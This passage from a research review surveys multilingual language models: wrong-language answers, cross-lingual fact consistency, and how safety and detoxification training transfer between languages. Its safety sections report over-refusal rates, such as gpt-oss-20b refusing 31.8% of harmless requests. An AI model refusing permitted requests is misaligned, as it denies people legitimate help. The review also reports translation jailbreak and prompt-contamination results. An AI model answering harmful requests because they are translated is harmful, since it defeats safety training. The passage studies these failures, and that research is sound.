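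As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose a small network that uses the model's state before each token to predict which scripts are acceptable. It blocks Chinese and Japanese tokens, or Latin ones, when they seem out of place, but never symbols, tokens of less common languages or the script of the preceding word. They trained the network without human labels, using the model's own likely next tokens after dividing out the lengths of the token embeddings.

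With the gate, the share of Qwen3 8B's translations containing stray Chinese or Japanese characters fell from 4.5% to 0.1%, and the share with stray Latin letters fell from 12.1% to 2.0%. Translation quality did not change. A gate trained without the length correction left stray Latin letters in 6.2% of translations, which suggests the imbalance matters.

Blocking a script can also remove legitimate mixing, such as "Python" in a Korean sentence. The gate allowed the English in 86.7% of the cases where human annotators judged that Qwen3 8B had used it naturally. On sentences whose human translations contain Latin letters, the share of the model's answers with such letters fell from 46.3% to 25.9%. The share in the human translations was 38.4%, so the gate probably blocks Latin letters too often. Retraining the model can cause a similar problem. To avoid translation requests, *TLPO* (2026)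 leaves out every training prompt with characters from outside the target language, which also excludes many ordinary mixed-language requests.

### Questions that mix Korean and English

Bilingual users often mix languages without saying which one they want the answer in. Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *OLA*, found that only about 13% of 335 real conversations mixing Korean and English specified one. They then built a test from questions such as an English sentence about exercise that contained the Korean words for "warm-up set". Native speakers judged which language each answer should be in, and normally chose the one that supplied the question's grammar.

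When the grammar was Korean, the models answered in Korean more than 99% of the time. When the grammar was English and only some nouns were Korean, the percentage of answers in English was much lower:

| Model | Answers in English |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.4% |
| EXAONE 4 | 52.3% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 57.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 75.2% |

When the prompt named the language to answer in, all the models used it almost every time, so they were able to write in it. They seem to have relied on superficial clues to choose a language. A model was more likely to answer in Korean if more of the prompt's characters were Korean, or if its last word was. When English questions contained Chinese nouns, GPT-5.1 answered in English only 8.8% of the time.

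Oh and colleagues trained OLMo 3.1 further on only 1,079 pairs of answers, teaching it to prefer the answer in the expected language over one in the wrong language. Its pass rate on English questions with Korean nouns rose from 57.4% to 66.3%. With Chinese nouns, which were not in the training pairs, it rose from 32.5% to 49.1%. The paper's text gives slightly lower final figures than its table. But the pass rate fell from 47.9% to 43.8% for English instructions accompanied by a Korean passage, so the model had not learned a general rule.

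A stray sentence in the prompt can have a similar effect, even when the sentence includes an instruction to ignore it. In *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination*, Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026) put a Hindi sentence with such an instruction before English trivia questions. Llama 3.1 8B used Hindi script in 58% of its answers. The smaller Llama 3.2 3B, which has the same vocabulary and also supports Hindi, did so in 1.2%. Qwen 2.5 3B never did, but the share of questions it declined to answer rose from 35% to 73%.

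With the Hindi sentence in the prompt, Llama 3.1 gave Hindi-script answers to 148 questions that it had answered correctly without the sentence. Of these answers, 120 were still correct, such as "Colombia" spelled in Hindi letters. A program that looks only for the English spelling would mark all 120 wrong. Marwah and colleagues tested stray text in prompts, so their results do not show what the same text would do in pretraining.

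### Is mixed-language pretraining text to blame?

On the gardening page, nine words of French follow an English sentence for no reason related to its meaning. A model trained on many such pages could learn that languages sometimes change abruptly. But the page then returns to English, so the model could equally learn to resume the original language after an interruption.

Unrelated text in a second language is too rare to directly explain the worst results. It appeared in about 0.3% of the documents that Shao and colleagues examined, so a model that wrote pages exactly like those would include it in about 0.3% of them. Llama 3 8B used the wrong language in over 60% of its answers. The best chat models did so in less than 1% of theirs, and for them this comparison does not rule out stray text as a direct cause.

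Later training has a much clearer effect. The multilingual version of Llama 3 had the same pretraining as the original, including any junk in it, but its failure rate was 3.2%, compared with 63.5% for the original. Later training can also cause wrong-language answers. *CC-Tuning* (2025) reports that they were frequent with a method whose training examples often have a prompt in one language and an answer in another. The other methods it compared did not have this problem.

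Oh and colleagues compared Qwen 2.5 and OLMo 3 models before and after training on human preferences. After this training, the models answered questions that mixed Korean and English in Korean more often, including when users would expect English. Characters from unrelated third languages also became more common. A further stage that rewarded correct answers, as checked by a program, partly reversed the shift towards Korean. However, Zhang and colleagues note that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 mixed languages when training rewarded only correct answers, and that adding a reward for keeping to one language slightly lowered its performance.

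An imbalance between languages in pretraining probably also contributes. This is consistent with Llama 3's drift into English and the short vectors of tokens from less common languages, but it does not easily explain why GPT-5.1 answers English questions in Chinese. Oh and colleagues suggest that mixed-language training examples may more often have non-English answers, but they did not examine any training data.

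Decoding settings, which control how a program picks from the model's likely tokens, seem to matter less. Always taking the top token reduced stray Chinese and Japanese characters in Qwen3 8B's translations only from 4.5% to 4.2%, as expected if the wrong token is often the top choice. Under-trained tokens can also produce irrelevant Chinese phrases. A fault in the software that runs a model could also corrupt its choice of tokens, so a few odd answers from an online service are weak evidence about the model's training text.

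When Shao and colleagues removed bilingual documents from the training data, their model wrote English more often when asked for German. This is the closest available test that changes the training data, and it suggests that mixed-language text is not what causes answers in the wrong language. However, it covered only translation, using a model that had no later training. An experiment on stray fragments is still missing, and it would need to give every model the same later training before testing it on ordinary questions.

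### Consistency between languages

A model is cross-lingually consistent if it gives the same answer to the same question in different languages. If it answers "Paris" when asked in English for the capital of France, it should also name Paris when asked in Arabic. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, measure this against English:

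consistency = (facts correct in both languages) / (facts correct in at least one).

Suppose a model knows 80 of 100 facts in English and 50 in French, including 45 that it knows in both. It knows 85 facts in at least one language, so its consistency is 45/85, or 53%. If it knows only 20 facts in Arabic, all of which it also knows in English, its consistency between Arabic and English is 20/80, or 25%. A low score can mean that the model never learned the facts in one language, even if what it knows in that language never contradicts what it knows in English. Repeating the same mistake in both languages also doesn't raise the score.

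Liu and colleagues tested recall of 1,197 facts in 12 languages, using versions of the Allen Institute's OLMo 7B saved during pretraining. The model's accuracy in English reached about 80% after 209 billion tokens and then hardly changed up to 1.7 trillion. In the other languages, consistency rose and fell with accuracy, because the model nearly always recalled a fact in English if it recalled it in another language.

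They also counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject and the answer, such as France and Paris. The correlation between the logarithm of this count and the chance of a correct answer was 0.93. For each language, they then found the count that best separated the facts the model got right from those it got wrong. This threshold correctly classified 84% of facts in Greek and 83% in Arabic, but only 60% in Spanish and 63% in Catalan.

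The exceptions were mostly facts that the model knew even though they were rare in that language. Catalan had 384 of these. Liu and colleagues attribute most of them to transfer from English, where the same facts were common. This transfer was limited, appeared mainly early in training and mostly affected certain kinds of fact involving names. Languages in the Latin alphabet seemed to benefit most, perhaps because a name like "Paris" can have the same spelling in both languages. Shared spellings also make the counts less precise, because a search for "France" and "Paris" finds both English and French documents.

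### Removing facts from the Persian text

Counting how often a fact appears in the training text is not enough to show where a model learned it. Famous facts are common in most languages, so a model that correctly answers a Persian question about where Einstein died may have learned the answer from Persian text, carried it over from English or guessed a likely city. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities by removing facts from the Persian text and training again.

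The researchers started with a 572-million-parameter English model and continued its pretraining on about 60 billion tokens of Persian, plus some English to keep it from forgetting what it had already learned. They repeated this with several versions of the Persian text. The test covered 500 facts, each with five possible answers. The wrong answers were plausible, such as other large cities in the same country, to make guessing from a name harder.

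| Persian text | Share removed | Accuracy in Persian | Accuracy in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, English model only | – | 26.0% | 55.2% |
| Full corpus | 0% | 46.6% | 52.6% |
| Without sentences naming both subject and answer | 0.6% | 40.0% | 52.8% |
| Without any sentence naming the subject | 8.5% | 32.4% | 51.6% |
| Sentences naming the subject replaced by neutral ones | 8.1% | 28.0% | 52.2% |
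| Random sentences removed, facts kept | 7.8% | 47.2% | 54.2% |

This design gives stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers chose which facts were missing. The questions were the same in both cases, so how famous the facts are cannot explain the drop from 46.6% to 32.4%. The smaller amount of text cannot explain it either, since removing almost as many random sentences did no harm. The model's English knowledge also stayed about the same.

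The English-only model scored 26.0%, so the full Persian corpus added 20.6 points. With no Persian sentences naming the subjects, the gain was 6.4 points, about 30% as large. This smaller gain is a rough estimate of transfer from English. It could be too high, because a model that has learned Persian may also guess better, or too low, because the model had never seen the subjects' names in Persian script.

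Oji and colleagues found another sign that some transfer was real. After training without the subjects, the model gave correct Persian answers for 39.9% of the facts it got right in English and 24.4% of those it got wrong. The English-only model had almost no gap. There was hardly any transfer for subjects that appeared fewer than 1,000 times in the English text, and even for the most frequent subjects, the model did much better when the Persian text mentioned them too.

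The neutral sentences were meant to teach the model the Persian names without the facts, but accuracy fell to 28.0%. Oji and colleagues suggest that repeated template sentences may have weakened the link to what the model knew in English. But with only 500 questions and one model for each version, a gap of 4.4 points could be due to chance. The experiment also covers only one small model and two languages with different scripts, and transfer may be easier between languages that share a script, such as English and Spanish.

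### Meaningful mixing and accidental mixing

Training that links the words of two languages can make a model more consistent. In *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025) gave models unfinished English sentences such as "Paris is the capital of", then replaced "Paris" with its name in one of 52 other languages. A model that links both names to the same city should predict the same next words.

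Two versions of the encoder XLM-RoBERTa with additional training made more consistent predictions than the standard model, especially for languages in non-Latin scripts. One was trained on code-switched text, and the other to match words in translated sentences. Ordinary instruction tuning helped little, and the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B was no more consistent than the base version.

The code-switched model had an advantage in this test because the test sentences mix languages. Ai and colleagues say their findings also hold for complete translations, but they measured whether predictions matched, and matching predictions can both be wrong. The gains may also not carry over to chat models, because XLM-RoBERTa is an encoder.

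Models that generate text have benefited less. Gaber and colleagues, whose word swaps barely helped models use facts learned in English to answer in Arabic or the reverse, also trained a model to represent translated passages similarly, but this worked little better. They had more success when they replaced every Arabic word with an English dictionary equivalent before training, while keeping the Arabic word order. In ordinary training, one appearance of a fact in the other language was worth 0.9% of an appearance in the language of the question. With the replacement, it was worth 12.6%. For Russian, the figure rose from 1.9% to 23.3%.

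The benefit depended on what the shared tokens meant. The value fell to 3.0% when Gaber and colleagues shuffled the dictionary, so that each Arabic word became an unrelated English one, and to about zero when they only spelled the Arabic words in Latin letters. In both cases the two languages still shared tokens, but those tokens no longer meant the same thing.

The type of meaningful mixing may matter too. Wang and colleagues trained models on Chinese and English text with only one kind of mixing at a time. Sentences that continued the text in the other language lowered perplexity on Chinese the most, while sentences followed by their translation helped least. The differences were not clear in test accuracy, and the experiment did not measure consistency. Still, translations may be the best text for learning to translate without being the best for sharing other abilities between languages.

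All these methods rely on related content in both languages, which accidental boilerplate lacks. An English article that gives the French word for "apple tree" beside the English one helps a model connect the two words, along with facts about pruning learned in either language. The French plug-in warning doesn't help in this way, because the text around it is not about software. At most, a model could learn about Flash Player from the French warning and separately from English ones.

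Cleaning could affect consistency more than the junk does, because it can remove facts by mistake. In the Persian experiment, removing 7.8% of the text at random did no harm as long as every sentence about the tested facts stayed in. Removing the 0.6% that named both a subject and its answer lowered accuracy by 6.6 points. If a filter discards a good Persian page because of an English menu, the model might miss facts that it won't learn from English text.

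## Does mixed-language junk affect how safety training carries over between languages?

No published study appears to have varied the page junk in pretraining text and then measured a model's safety in several languages. Experiments do support parts of the argument for an effect. Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and avoid toxic output, carries over between languages partly through representations they share, and pretraining text shapes those representations. The claim that junk changes them enough to affect this transfer is only a conjecture.

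In the closest test, Xing and colleagues retrained chat models on viral posts, which made the models more willing to follow harmful instructions. They kept only posts in ASCII, a character set without accented letters or non-Latin scripts, so most of the text was probably English. The result also depended on how they defined junk. When they selected junk for its content, such as clickbait and conspiracy theories, Llama 3 8B's harmfulness score was 84.4, compared with 83.8 after training on the control posts. A second safety test showed a larger gap, 70.2 against 61.8. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025), a study of harmful content in web datasets, covers only English. It leaves other languages, and training models on filtered and unfiltered text, to future work.

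### How large is the safety gap between languages?

The safety gap between English and other languages varies widely between current models, and some are safer in other languages. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, produced versions of 200 harmful English requests in 60 languages. The table gives the percentage of requests each model answered harmfully and the percentage of similar but harmless requests it refused.

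| Model | Harmful answers, original English | Harmful answers, translated | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 4.6 |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5 | 13.0 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.0 | 0.4 | 31.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 7.7 |

Olmo 3.1 would have looked perfectly safe in an English-only test. Which language gets safer answers can also depend on the requests. On a second set of 500, 3.2% of Gemma 4's answers were harmful after translation, compared with 0.8% in English. The translated versions also replaced some of the original wording, so language may not account for the whole difference. The refusal rates for harmless requests are probably too high, because human experts agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked.

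Older results showed a larger gap. In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4's rate of harmful answers averaged about 30% in nine languages with little training text, such as Hausa and Igbo, and under 1% in nine widely used ones. These rates leave out irrelevant answers, which made up 18 to 35% of all answers in the languages with little training text.

### Reducing toxicity in many languages through English

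Training in English alone can make a model less toxic in other languages. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, used preference tuning, in which a model learns from pairs of texts, one preferred and one rejected. Their method was direct preference optimization (DPO). For each text, let *r* be the probability that the model now gives it, divided by the probability that the model gave it before tuning. DPO reduces

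loss = −ln σ(β(ln *r*(preferred) − ln *r*(rejected))),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−z)) and β controls how strongly the method holds the model to its starting point. Both ratios start at 1, which gives a loss of 0.69. If the preferred text becomes twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, the loss falls to 0.63 with β = 0.1.

Li, Yong and Bach tuned six models on 24,576 English pairs, each with a toxic and a harmless continuation of the same prompt. They then gave the models prompts in 17 languages and generated 25 short continuations of each. With mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters, the chance that at least one of the 25 was toxic fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. With Llama 3 8B, it fell from 64.2% to 20.1%. Toxicity may have fallen less in the larger models because their training method changed less than 2% of their parameters. The tuned models also wrote somewhat less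 fluently.

To explain the transfer, the researchers looked at individual neurons in mGPT. A neuron responds to a pattern in the model's current state and then adds a fixed list of numbers to that state, making certain tokens more likely. The combined effect of the neurons in one layer is

output = *a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + …,

where *a* is the strength of a neuron's response and *v* is its list. Li, Yong and Bach used English comments to find 36 neurons, out of 196,608, that promoted toxic text. Some promoted related words in several languages at once. Suppressing the 36 neurons lowered the average toxicity score across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. After English preference tuning, these neurons responded less to toxic prompts in all the languages. If the same neuron promotes an English insult and a Spanish one, training against the first also reduces the second.

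The transfer was strongest in languages that the model represented most like English. Li, Yong and Bach took 200 toxic prompts in each language and measured how often a prompt's closest match in English was its own translation. The correlation between this rate and the percentage fall in toxicity was 0.73. Toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, which were also among the languages with the least text in mGPT's pretraining. The correlation therefore can't separate the effect of similar representations from the effect of more pretraining text. The study covers only languages with moderate or large amounts of text, because the toxicity scorer, Perspective API, does not support languages with less.

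These findings make it unlikely that stray foreign fragments affect safety in large languages. Shao and colleagues found that removing all bilingual documents, including those with unrelated boilerplate, only slightly reduced models' ability to match sentences between languages. A French plug-in warning in an English article should therefore have little effect on this kind of transfer, although nobody has measured toxicity after removing such documents.

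### Why refusals carry over less evenly

Refusing a harmful request requires a model to recognise the harm and respond in a particular way, and this seems to transfer between languages less reliably than a reduction in toxic text. Shen and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on safety examples in five widely used languages and five smaller ones. Its rate of harmful answers fell from 77.4% to 57.4% in the widely used languages, but only from 80.4% to 70.6% in the smaller ones. They concluded that the main obstacle is the shortage of pretraining text in the smaller languages. But they had machine-translated the safety examples, and poor translations into languages such as Kamba could also explain the smaller improvement.

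Later experiments have had more success with safety examples in the target languages. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) started with versions of Llama 3.1 that had largely lost their ability to refuse. They trained these models with DPO on 2,889 English examples, or on the same number in each of 12 European languages. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the models answered harmfully.

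| Model | Test languages | Before training | English examples only | Examples in all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | six larger | 59.8 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 8 billion parameters | six smaller | 59.0 | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| 70 billion parameters | six larger | 67.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 70 billion parameters | six smaller | 68.7 | 9.1 | 0.8 |

English examples removed most of the harmful answers in every group. With the 70-billion-parameter model, examples in all 12 languages lowered the rate much further, especially in Slovenian, where it was 19.8% after English training and 1.5% after multilingual training. The smaller model did worse in the smaller languages after multilingual training, so the evidence for the paper's conclusion that English alone is insufficient comes mainly from the larger model. The multilingual set also had 12 times as many examples. Because the original models had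 already been through safety training, the English examples may have partly restored old behaviour, which would make the transfer look stronger than it is.

In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that carry refusals from one language to another. They compared neurons' responses to harmful and ordinary requests, then searched for safety-related neurons in neighbouring layers that were active together or influenced each other, calling these connections safety pathways. English shared a small number of these pathways with each of nine other languages. Disabling the shared pathways in Llama 3.1 8B raised harmful answers from 31% to 53%, while disabling the same number of random ones made almost no difference.

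Miao and colleagues then trained only the neurons in the English pathways, less than 1% of the model's parameters. One version used English safety examples, and the other added translations into other languages. The table gives the average percentage of harmful answers on two multilingual tests.

| Model | Safety examples | AdvBench-x | MultiJail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | English only | 1.2 | 3.9 |
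| Gemma 2 9B | English and other languages | 0.2 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | English only | 5.9 | 23.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | English and other languages | 1.8 | 8.3 |

Before training, Gemma's scores were 3.8% and 12.3%, so English examples alone produced most of its improvement. Qwen3's improvement depended much more on examples in the other languages. The columns for its published starting scores seem to be swapped, judging by other results in the same paper. If so, English-only training barely changed its MultiJail score.

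A simple approximation explains why a few examples in the target language can help. Let *g* be the gradient of the loss on safety examples in one language, which gives the direction in which that loss rises fastest. After a small training step of size η, the change in the loss for the other language is roughly

−η(*g*(other) · *g*(English) + α|*g*(other)|²),

counting only the shared parameters. The first product is positive if both languages call for similar changes, and English training then helps the other language. If they call for different changes, it can be zero or negative. The second term comes from examples in the other language, with weight α, and it always reduces the loss. Miao and colleagues found that shared pathways generally worked more similarly to English in languages with more pretraining text, and less so in languages such as Nepali. *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered*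 (2026), a study of harmful examples in later training, also found that languages share only some of the layers most involved in safety.

Developers may not need safety examples in every language. Miao and colleagues trained Gemma 2 on four of five languages, leaving out a different one each time. On MultiJail, the average rate of harmful answers in the omitted language still fell from 10.1% to 3.9%. Neuwinger and colleagues trained models on safety examples in up to 44 languages and found that languages left out of training improved almost as much. Llama 3.1 8B's rate of harmful answers across their 60-language test fell from 15.9% to 2.0%, but its school mathematics score also fell, from 84.0% to 68.5%.

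### Could noisy text weaken safety in small languages?

Junk could affect safety most in languages where it makes up most of the corpus, as it does for some small languages. A model trained on pages mislabelled as Lombard may learn too little Lombard to recognise a harmful request in it. Researchers have measured the noise in such corpora, and they have also found that safety training carries over less well to languages with little text. It is a conjecture that the noise contributes to this weakness, beyond the effect of having little good text.

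Evidence from Swahili makes it plausible that mixed-language junk affects how safety training carries over between languages. In *LASA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen 2.5 7B safety training only in English, Chinese and Korean. Six standard methods reduced the rate of harmful answers to between 0 and 4% in those three languages, but left it at 44 to 57% in Swahili, where it had been 56% before training.

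Yang and colleagues then examined how each layer represents the same requests in ten languages. The early and late layers group the requests mainly by language, while the middle layers group them by meaning. The researchers trained a small classifier on one middle layer to recognise harmful requests, again using only English, Chinese and Korean, and taught the model to use the classifier's output when answering. This reduced harmful answers in Swahili to 13%. The model therefore already had much of the information it needed to recognise harm in Swahili, but ordinary safety training had not taught it to use that information.

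The classifier worked better in models that were more capable in Swahili. Yang and colleagues fitted its accuracy with the curve

safety accuracy = *c*(1 − *a e*^(−*b* × general accuracy)),

where general accuracy is the model's score on a Swahili version of the MMLU exam. The curve rises steeply at first and then levels off. It fits very closely (R² = 0.988), although that is less impressive for a curve with three adjustable constants and data from a single family of models.

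FineWeb2 found that discarding documents with low language scores improved models' general ability in Swahili. If the curve holds here, cleaner Swahili text should also help a model recognise harm. A direct test would pretrain models on cleaned and uncleaned Swahili text, give them identical safety training in English, and compare their answers to harmful and harmless Swahili requests. The harmless requests are needed because a model that understands little Swahili might give irrelevant answers to everything and appear safe. The models should also train on equal amounts of genuine Swahili, to separate the effect of junk from the effect of having less text.

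### Harmful text that English filters miss

A filter made for English can miss harmful text in other languages. A list of banned English words might reject a casino's spam page in English but accept its Swahili translation. A blocklist of web addresses works in any language, but only for sites that its makers have found.

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models. Some developers reported removing harmful text with methods such as word lists, toxicity classifiers and address blocklists, but those of several major models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, reported no method. They also tested seven filters on English text from Common Crawl and found large differences in how much the filters removed. For example, one word list removed 4.2% of the sentences that mentioned Western women, while one toxicity classifier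 removed 0.13%. Even in English, then, readers can infer little about how much harmful text remains from a developer's statement that it was filtered.

Some developers do filter other languages. *WanJuanSiLu* (2025) describes a web dataset for languages with little available text, filtered using an address blocklist, multilingual word lists, and a classifier for pornography, gambling, drugs and violence. The classifier is based on XLM-RoBERTa, so it can use what that model learned about many languages.

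Researchers have measured harmful spam in developers' data, such as the adult pages in FineWeb2's Slovak corpus, and found traces of it in GPT-4o's Chinese vocabulary. The idea that leftover spam makes a model less likely to refuse harmful requests in Slovak or Chinese is a conjecture. A casino advert is very different from an answer to a dangerous request, so a model could learn to reproduce such adverts without becoming more willing to answer such requests.

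### Toxic text and later detoxification

Removing all toxic text from pretraining can make a model harder to detoxify afterwards. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that toxicity filters made a model less likely to write toxic text but also worse at recognising it. Filters for general quality instead made toxic output more common.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested how toxic pretraining data affects later efforts to make a model less toxic. They pretrained 1-billion-parameter Olmo models on about 20 billion tokens of C4, plus enough posts from the message board 4chan to make up 0 to 25% of the text. They kept the amount of C4 fixed so that the toxic posts did not displace clean text, and trained two models for each mixture. They then tried several ways of reducing toxicity, including steering, which shifts the model's internal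 state away from toxicity as it generates text. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on the English test ToxiGen.

| Later treatment | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model with 4chan text was more toxic at first but less toxic after every treatment. With weak steering, both models predicted ordinary text about equally well. Strong steering damaged the model with 4chan text more, raising its loss to 3.23, compared with 2.88 for the other model, so the last row overstates the 4chan model's advantage. Steering helped most with about 10% 4chan text and helped less with more.

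Li, Chen and colleagues suggest that a model represents toxicity more distinctly when it has seen more of it. They measure how much a feature, such as toxicity, overlaps with others by

entanglement of feature *i* = the largest |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| over all other features *j*,

where each *v* is a direction of length 1 in the model's internal state. If toxicity and medicine have an overlap of 0.8, moving the state one unit away from toxicity also moves it 0.8 units along the medical direction, which may damage medical answers. With an overlap of 0.2, the side effect is much smaller. In a tiny artificial model, a rare feature became less entangled as its share of the training data grew. In the Olmo models, the researchers instead tested how well simple classifiers could detect toxicity from the internal state. Accuracy was about 1 percentage point higher with 25% of 4chan text than with none, which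 supports the explanation but is a small difference.

This effect was measured in small English models with deliberately added toxic posts. It gives no reason to leave in menus, cookie notices or foreign adverts, which contain little that would help a model recognise toxicity. Toxic text in one language might also make detoxification easier in another, but this is a conjecture. The neurons that Li, Yong and Bach found give some reason to expect it, since they promote toxic words in several languages at once. If so, a developer who removed toxic text only from the English part of a corpus might still benefit from the toxic Spanish or Russian text left behind. However, the model might also produce more toxic text in those languages if later training did not reach them.
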